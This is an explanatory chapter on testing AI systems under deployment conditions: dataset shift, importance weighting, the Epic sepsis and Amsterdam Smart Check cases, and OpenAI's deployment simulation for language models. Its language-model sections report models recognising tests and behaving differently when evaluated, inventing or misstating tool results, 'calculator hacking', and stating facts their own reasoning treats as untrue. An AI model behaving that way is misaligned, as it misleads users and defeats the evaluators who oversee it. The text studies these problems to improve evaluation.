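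A table that compares test and deployment data one variable at a time also misses differences in how variables combine. Suppose that in each dataset, 20% of the X-rays come from patients over 80 and 20% come from portable machines. The table will show no difference, even if these two groups are largely the same images in the deployment data but not in the test data.

A classifier can find such combinations. The tester pools equal numbers of test and deployment cases, labels each with its origin, and trains a classifier on part of the pool to predict that origin. If the two datasets are alike, the classifier should be right about half the time on the remaining cases. *Failing Loudly* (2018) uses a binomial test to compare the classifier's accuracy with chance. If the datasets were alike, the probability of a result at least as far from half as 550 correct answers in 1,000 would be about 0.2%.

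The size of the difference matters more than the p-value. A classifier that gets 50,500 of 100,000 cases right can barely tell the datasets apart, but it has the same p-value as one that gets 550 of 1,000 right.

If the classifier finds a difference, that doesn't establish that the system performs worse on the deployment data. *Failing Loudly* recommends looking at the cases the classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment data. They might all come from a new make of machine, which could be a real problem for the X-ray tool, or all carry a new hospital logo in the corner, which probably isn't a problem.

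The classifier is limited too, because it uses only inputs and so can't detect a change in how they relate to outcomes, as with the pneumonia pattern. Maia Polo, Izbicki and Lacerda (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, therefore offer separate tests for changes in the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them. Testing the relation, however, requires someone to establish the correct answer for at least some deployment cases.

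### Correcting by weighting

If only the mix of cases has changed, the tester can estimate performance in deployment by weighting the old test results:

estimated error rate = (1/n) × sum over the test cases of w(x) × loss

w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_test(x)

The loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and n is the number of test cases. With this method, called importance weighting, each test case counts four times if its kind is four times as common in deployment as in the test. The method resembles weighting by known chances of selection, except that the tester has to estimate the weights.

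Suppose the X-ray tool has a test set of 2,000 images and a new hospital has older patients.

| Age | Share of test set | Share at new hospital | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 3% |
| 50 to 80 | 45% | 50% | 1.11 | 6% |
| Over 80 | 5% | 20% | 4 | 15% |

The unweighted error rate is about 5%, and the weighted one is 6.9%. The price is precision, which the effective sample size roughly measures:

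effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size here is about 1,300, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 1,300 images drawn at the new hospital. If only 1% of the test images came from patients over 80, each of those 20 images would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would drop to about 430.

When reporting results by group, the tester should calculate the weights within each group, because the women at the new hospital may differ from the women in the test set. Each group then has its own effective sample size, which the tester should report next to the group's error rate.

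With many inputs, nobody can tabulate p(x), but the classifier that detects the shift can also supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of test and deployment cases and gives a test case a probability q of coming from the deployment, that case's weight is q / (1 − q). In the example, a patient over 80 has a q of 0.8 and so a weight of 4. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated.

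### When weighting fails

Weighting can't help where the two datasets don't overlap. If the test set contains no images from portable machines, there is nothing to weight, and the formula will give an error rate for the fixed machines without any warning. If a classifier can separate the datasets almost perfectly, they overlap very little, and the shift is nearly impossible to correct. The tester can restrict the estimate to the kinds of case that both datasets contain, but should then say which patients the estimate leaves out.

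The causes of a difference are harder to spot when the data don't record them. The new hospital's patients may be sicker than test patients of the same age, and weighting by age won't fix the estimate if the data don't record how ill people were. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this can undermine results by group in particular. If a person's chance of being in the data depends on both the outcome and other characteristics, even a model that fits those data perfectly may fail in the full population. Testers can't detect the problem from the data alone, so they have to make explicit assumptions about how cases were selected.

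Weighting by inputs also fails when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, because it is valid only if the system errs equally often on the same input in the test data and in deployment. If only the base rate of the outcome has changed, the tester can weight by outcome instead, using p_deployment(y) / p_test(y). If the meaning of the inputs has changed, as with COVID-19, the tester has to collect and label new cases.

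A few hundred such cases are a useful check in any event. If the weighted forecast is a 6.9% error rate but the tool errs on 12% of 300 randomly chosen images from the new hospital, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the tester should stop relying on the weights.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a medical model performing worse outside its developer's tests is Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gave patients a running score from 0 to 100.

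In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported much better results.

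Differences between patients were only part of the explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition of when it began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model can gain accuracy from these orders without giving anyone an early warning.

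Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had adapted it to local data. The first version ran silently on the same patients. The first version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second version did better in all four systems.

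| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Correct flags at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These AUROCs are in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for the new version. This agreement is an improvement on the company's record, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models had generally scored lower in outside studies than in the company's own.

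A hospital can't take a threshold from another hospital's validation, even for the same product. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. If Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would get many more false alarms.

The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count. The study excluded them because the second version gives no reliable score in that hour without one. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital has to count them to know what share of all its sepsis cases the model will catch.

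Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. AUROC therefore varied about as much with the definition as it did with the hospital in the four-system study.

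The mix of patients mattered even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most people in the study went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, so including them makes the ranking task easier. A hospital that plans to use the model only for admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

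*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston. It used the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. The results were similar across racial groups but differed by age.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Share caught | Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged |
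|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 8.9% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 32.2% |

Overall, the model wrongly flagged 12.4% of patients without sepsis. At a hospital where half of these patients are over 69 and a tenth are under 34, it would wrongly flag nearly 20% if its rate for each age group stayed the same. The overall figure would therefore be a poor basis for deciding how many nurses such a hospital needs to answer alerts.

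AUROC doesn't show this pattern. It was 0.87 for the youngest patients, slightly above the overall 0.86, though the model missed nearly two thirds of their sepsis cases at the chosen threshold. The four-system study found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with differences in sepsis rates, but it compared groups by AUROC, so it could have missed a gap like the one at Tufts.

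Tuttle and colleagues also counted each prediction separately instead of giving each patient a single result. The AUROC then fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Testers have to count results in the same units as the alerts staff will receive.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A correction to Amsterdam's Smart Check worked on past data and then failed in use. The city built the model to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the code and calculated error counts by group for them. The main analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

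The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use nationality, gender or age. The training data were about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy". In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people.

The city compared groups by the share of all their members whom the model wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city also ran that version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. In this test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

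The developers then reweighted the training data rather than the test results. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, did the reverse for Western applicants, and retrained the model. On the earlier applications, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

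| Process | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it flagged more people than the city had planned and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. However, according to the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

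A change in the base rate probably explains why the model flagged too many cases. A model trained on data in which half the cases merit investigation will give scores that are too high for a population in which few do. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold could have fixed this. The change in base rate wouldn't explain why the disparities changed direction, and nobody seems to have established the cause.

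Chance is one possible explanation for the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, a ratio of 1.22. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, which includes zero. If wrong flags were twice as common in both groups, the same ratio would be borderline statistically significant. On these assumptions, "inconclusive" fairly describes the evidence for a gap, and equally the evidence for any claim that the model was fair.

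The investigators' judgement may also have played a part. The pilot's pattern matches the caseworkers', and in both cases city staff decided which flags were wrong. If staff were less willing to clear non-Dutch applicants, they would record fewer wrong flags for that group whichever process did the flagging. This is speculation, but the published error counts don't rule it out.

Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting by nationality also widened that gap. The city hadn't included parenthood in its own bias analysis.

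In November 2023 the city stopped the pilot and went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Comparing forecasts with results after release

The pre-release test gives a forecast for each group, which the deployer can compare with what happens in use. Suppose the X-ray tool is forecast to miss 15% of pneumonia cases in patients over 80. A hospital with 60 such cases in a quarter should expect about 9 misses. If it finds 15 misses, the probability of doing at least that badly by chance is about 3%. That is worth investigating, but a hospital that checks ten groups every quarter will get about one such alarm a year even if nothing has changed.

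When an alarm persists, the hospital can recalculate the forecast with the current mix of patients. If the new forecast matches the results, the mix has changed, and the hospital may need more staff or a new threshold. If it doesn't, the cause may be the equipment, the labels or the disease itself. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, notes that even new laboratory hardware can make a model's predictions fail.

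Performance for small groups needs to be measured over longer periods. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's performance every week for nearly six months and detected no drift. They had around 240 sepsis cases a week, but only about 20 were among Black patients and 9 among Asian patients, so weekly figures for those groups would be mostly noise.

Outcomes may also arrive late. The veterans' score predicts events over 90 days, so nobody can fully check December's scores before March, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In the meantime, the deployer can watch the inputs and the share of each group that the system flags, where a sudden rise shows up within days. Error rates should cover only cases whose waiting period is over, because otherwise recent months will seem to have fewer bad outcomes than they do.

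### Outcomes seen only for selected people

Some outcomes are never observed. A welfare office learns whether an application was wrong mainly by investigating it, and it mainly investigates people the system flags. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

The error measures a deployer can calculate depend on whose outcomes it knows. Amsterdam's measure, wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group, requires outcomes only for flagged people. The false positive rate and the false negative rate also require outcomes for people the system did not flag. If a welfare model misses most of the errors in one group's applications, the deployer can't detect this from flagged cases alone.

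Staff can estimate how many cases a model misses by checking a random sample of those it didn't flag. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 applications, and 50 of the flags are correct. Staff then check 90 of the other 900 at random and find 3 with serious errors. Each represents 10 unflagged applications, so the model missed about 30 of roughly 80 applications with serious errors, a false negative rate of about 38%. An estimate based on three cases is very uncertain, and separate estimates by group need much larger samples. The checks also impose on people whom nobody suspects, which is a reason to limit them to paperwork and leave out home visits.

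Medicine has a subtler version of the problem. The four-system sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it missed anyone with untreated sepsis. An alert can also prompt doctors to order the culture and antibiotics, which then makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues consider this a possible source of inflated accuracy, though recorded sepsis rates didn't rise after the new model went live. Conversely, an alert may look like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the patient from deteriorating.

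### What a limited live pilot adds and risks

A silent trial, in which the output is hidden from staff, avoids some of these problems because the alerts can't influence treatment and a bad score can't hurt anyone. The trials at Mass General Brigham and Tufts both worked this way. A silent trial of Smart Check on incoming applications could have exposed the excess of flags before any applicant was investigated because of them.

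A live pilot can show how staff respond to the output, whether decisions improve, and how applicants or patients adapt. But its errors can harm the people in it. A wrong flag can delay a welfare applicant's payment or lead to a visit from an investigator.

A pilot can cause these harms and still be too small to show whether wrong-flag rates differ between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 9% and 11%, a study needs about 3,500 people in each group, or 7,000 altogether. Smart Check's pilot had fewer than a quarter of that total. The project manager wanted another 12 months, which at the pilot's pace might have brought the total close to 7,000, but with many more wrong flags.

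Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Assigning applications at random to the model or to caseworkers would have preserved the comparison and halved the number of people exposed to the model. It would also have halved the data on the model's errors, so the pilot would have needed to run longer. Before starting such a pilot, a city should work out how many cases it needs for the smallest group it intends to report on and decide what size of disparity would make it stop early.

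## Deployment-like tests for language models

The X-ray tool does one job, so a tester can describe its inputs. A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, accepts whatever its users type, whether a request for a cover letter or a question about a rash. A provider that builds a CV-sorting tool on such a model can still describe its own deployment, but the model's developer has to test for every use at once and can't list the uses beforehand.

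### Why ordinary test sets fall short

Developers usually test a model's safety with prompts (the texts a model responds to) that they wrote by hand or chose because earlier models had handled them badly. These prompts are good at exposing serious failures, but they can't show how often a failure will happen in ordinary use because they aren't a representative sample of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, warns that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

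The traffic also keeps changing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved each week. The typical variation during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this variation.

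Tools also make realistic testing harder. Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by searching the web, editing files or querying a company's database. An agent's next step depends on what these tools return, but developers don't want an unreleased model to act on live customer accounts. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that when the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents, tools that would change an account return invented replies in the correct format. The bank can run 100 test conversations in under ten minutes this way, and has caught failed tool calls. However, these tests don't cover delays, lasting changes or side effects.

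### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often tell that it is being tested, unlike an X-ray classifier. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a real user or a test. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have identified most of the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

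A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the OpenAI system card, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning included references to being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

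In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its results in opposite directions. Testers therefore can't correct for this gap by lowering every score a little.

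Counting how often a model mentions a test is an incomplete check. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without mentioning the test in writing. One remedy, which *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* includes in its survey, is to make tests resemble real use.

### Replaying real conversations

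OpenAI's version of this remedy is deployment simulation, a five-step method it described in June 2026. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists it among the company's methods as of December.

1. From recent conversations with the model now in service, the tester draws user messages at random. Each message keeps everything that came before it and loses everything that came after.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
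3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the tester fixes a grading instruction, and a second language model labels the replies. The share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast, which the tester freezes.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users, and the tester compares the two rates.

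The conversation log is the sampling frame, and every eligible message has the same chance of selection. The forecast is therefore a rate per reply, and people who write many messages count for more than people who write few. The same rate could mean that all users have a problem occasionally or that a small group of heavy users has it constantly.

The simulation stops after one new reply, so it can't capture how users would adapt to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

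Their main study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered content or conduct towards users that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, and nine covered misleading behaviour, such as inventing the results of a search. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strongest test, because the analyses of earlier models were retrospective.

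### How good the forecasts were

For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right 92% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts.

These percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model scored zero violations, so the prompts couldn't predict a direction. Without those three cases, the comparison is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10, which is weak evidence that deployment simulation is better. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times, so it shouldn't expect 92% accuracy from a new forecast.

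OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means forecasting 15 or 6.7. A much easier method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The table compares the two methods for some of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

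| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misstated tool results would triple, which the cheap method could not have done. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, would almost disappear. The behaviour instead became three times as common, reaching 21 times the predicted rate. A developer who relied on the forecast would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

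Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a test based on this score, where p is the forecast rate and K the number of misbehaving replies among N:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. Leaving out untrue facts would have given the simulation the better average, while leaving out misstated tool results would have made its average much worse. "No overall gain" is therefore an accurate report of the test, but 20 categories are too few to establish that the method has no advantage.

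The word "frozen" also needs qualifying. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts' advantage over estimates from the difficult prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April forecasts' advantage was borderline (p = 0.047), after a correction that the team made once it had seen the outcomes. The team therefore describes this result as not confirmatory.

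### The conversations left out

The study excluded users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It also excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. For technical reasons, it left out every conversation with an attached file. It considered only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before replying.

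These exclusions remove most of the uses that would be high-risk under the AI Act. An employer who screens applicants with a GPT model probably does so through the API or an Enterprise account, and probably attaches the CVs as files. The comparison after release had the same exclusions, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts are accurate for such uses. A provider of a CV-sorting tool would have to run the simulation on its own logs.

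OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so tests with deliberately difficult prompts are still needed for rarer failures.

### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model ask different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the real model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversation openings from its own deployment.

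Suppose a behaviour occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies after release. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gives a rate of 20 per 100,000. These conversations have the right openings, so the error, a factor of 2, must come from the simulated environment. Replaying it on GPT-5.2's conversations gives 30, because the older openings raise the rate by a factor of 1.5. This final forecast is only a quarter too low because the two errors partly cancel, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

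In the actual data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service's, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be better, but only a new comparison can establish that.

Before trusting a simulation of a new model, a deployer can test the method by replaying the current model on its own past conversations and checking whether the resulting rates match the known ones. If they don't, the forecast for the new model isn't very reliable.

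### Agents and simulated tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, since one session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues tested the method on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, with a language model simulating the tools' responses.

A judge model tested realism by trying to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the stand-in had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Simulated and real sessions with the same model also had similar rates of misbehaviour. This is better evidence than the judge's choices because, as *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out, a convincing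 simulation can still misrepresent the deployment.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 employee tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is inexact because that traffic came from a mix of models, but the gap is much wider than in the earlier study of ordinary chat, where the rate of test awareness in simulated conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

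When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This filter would miss cases where a model recognized a test but didn't say so. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about use inside the company, since outside users set different tasks.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Only the developer has the private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

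Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic. These forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 is compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 in 100,000. In the companion study by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. In 64% of cases, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

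That is surprisingly good for data two to three years old. It is enough for a first look at which failures are common, but not for deciding whether a failure rate is acceptable.

For the six categories closest to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This figure and the threefold average must have been averaged differently, since six such errors among 19 categories would push a plain average well above three. A few extreme misses may account for much of the 37-fold difference. WildChat is of little use here because two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

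An outside auditor also lacks access to the models' private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misleading behaviour rose only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to spot from the reply alone, rose about threefold.

### No results by language, region or user group

Neither study breaks its results down by language, region or user group. A forecast can be exactly right on average but badly wrong for some of the people it covers, so a deployer whose users mostly write in a less common language would learn little from it.

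The grader is a further concern. If it overlooks harassment in Tamil, it will do so in the simulation and again after release, and the two rates will agree. Only people who read Tamil can find this error, by grading a random sample of the replies themselves. (A small human sample can also correct the grader's figures, a technique that comes up later.)

Language would be the easiest breakdown to add because the tester can identify it from the text without collecting personal data. But a language with 1% of the traffic supplies only about 7,000 of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. If each conversation contributes one reply, calculator hacking would appear two or three times at the overall rate and about five times at double that rate. Those counts are too small to tell the two rates apart reliably, so the tester would need to oversample such languages, as with any small group.

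OpenAI runs separate tests for one group, users under 18. The Astra system card reports six categories of these tests, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. But the prompts are deliberately difficult and the tests apply stricter rules than those for adults, so the results don't show how often Astra fails with teenagers or how that compares with older users.

### Changing a name, a dialect or a language

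Most per-group tests of language models compare the replies to copies of a prompt that differ only in a feature that signals a group, such as a name. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should run every version repeatedly, and run some identical copies to see how often replies differ by chance. The tester also needs several names per group, because any one name may suggest a social class or an age as well.

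Changing only the name on a CV keeps everything else equal, which makes smaller gaps detectable. Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs, each under a name from group A and again under one from group B. The decision changes for 50 of them, 35 times in A's favour and 15 times in B's. The gap in invitation rates is 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4. If each group instead had a separate set of 1,000 CVs, with around a fifth of applicants invited, the margin would be about 3.6 points, too wide to detect such a gap reliably.

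In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real requests to ChatGPT under different user names and had a language model compare the replies. The quality of the answers was the same across groups. Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype appeared in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for older models on some kinds of task. The study covered mainly English, common American names, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and OpenAI has long since replaced the models. It also tested only chat, where the typical harm is a stereotype in a story, so its low rates are weak evidence about a tool that ranks job applicants.

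Studies of hiring have found larger effects. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

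Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that measured bias depends on how realistic the prompt is. Simple instructions against bias seemed to work in bare test prompts. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The two studies disagree about Black men, so a provider has good reason to test its own tool with its own prompts rather than rely on a published finding. The bare prompts may have looked fair because the models recognised the test, since two plain CVs with names that suggest race or gender resemble a bias test. This is a guess, but Hsu and Arnesen's results on test objectives make it worth checking.

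In medicine, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same clinical details, one without any label and 31 that placed the patient in some group. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. The comparison with doctors' judgement is essential in such a test because some differences may be justified. For example, a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover.

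Testers can change the language in the same way. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same exam questions in 29 languages and found accuracy gaps of up to about 24 percentage points between languages. The gaps may be smaller in newer models. Part of any gap may come from poor translations, which lower a model's score.

### Whether a changed name can stand in for a real user

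The main objection to these tests is that they change only the name, but people from different groups also write differently and ask about different things.

Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers. In a hypothetical trial, the models convicted 68.7% of the writers using African American English and 62.1% of those using standard American English. Yet when the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the same models associated them with much more positive qualities. A tester who only named the group would have missed the bias, and could even have concluded that the models favoured Black people.

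*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered the style of patients' messages to four models. Typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain wording made the models 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. The models also made about 7% more errors for women, and a gap remained after the researchers removed every explicit sign of the patient's gender. Something else in the messages must have caused this remaining gap, and changing "she" to "he" would not reveal it.

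Changing the dialect or style of test texts only partly solves the problem, because the tester has to write convincingly as somebody else. Using a language model to write them is questionable, given the earlier finding that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so it is safer to use texts by real speakers.

Rewriting does not help with the second half of the objection, that groups ask about different things. A model might err on 2% of simple questions and 10% of medical ones, whoever asks. If medical questions make up 10% of group A's questions and 40% of group B's, and the rest are simple, the error rate is 2.8% for A and 5.2% for B. A name test would correctly show that names do not affect the model's answers, even though people in B receive wrong answers almost twice as often.

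Comparing real users' outcomes would reveal that gap, but not its cause. The result would also depend on how the tester measures a bad outcome. For example, if one group complains less readily than another, counting complaints will make the model look better for that group than it is.

The two methods work best when applied to the same conversations. A provider could draw a random sample of real conversation openings from each group, as in deployment simulation, and have the new model reply to them. The difference in error rates estimates the gap the groups will experience. The provider could then change only the names in those openings and run them again to measure how much the names contribute to that gap. It has to know which group each opening came from, but the text seldom shows this reliably, except when the groups are defined by language.

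## Choosing the groups and establishing who belongs to them

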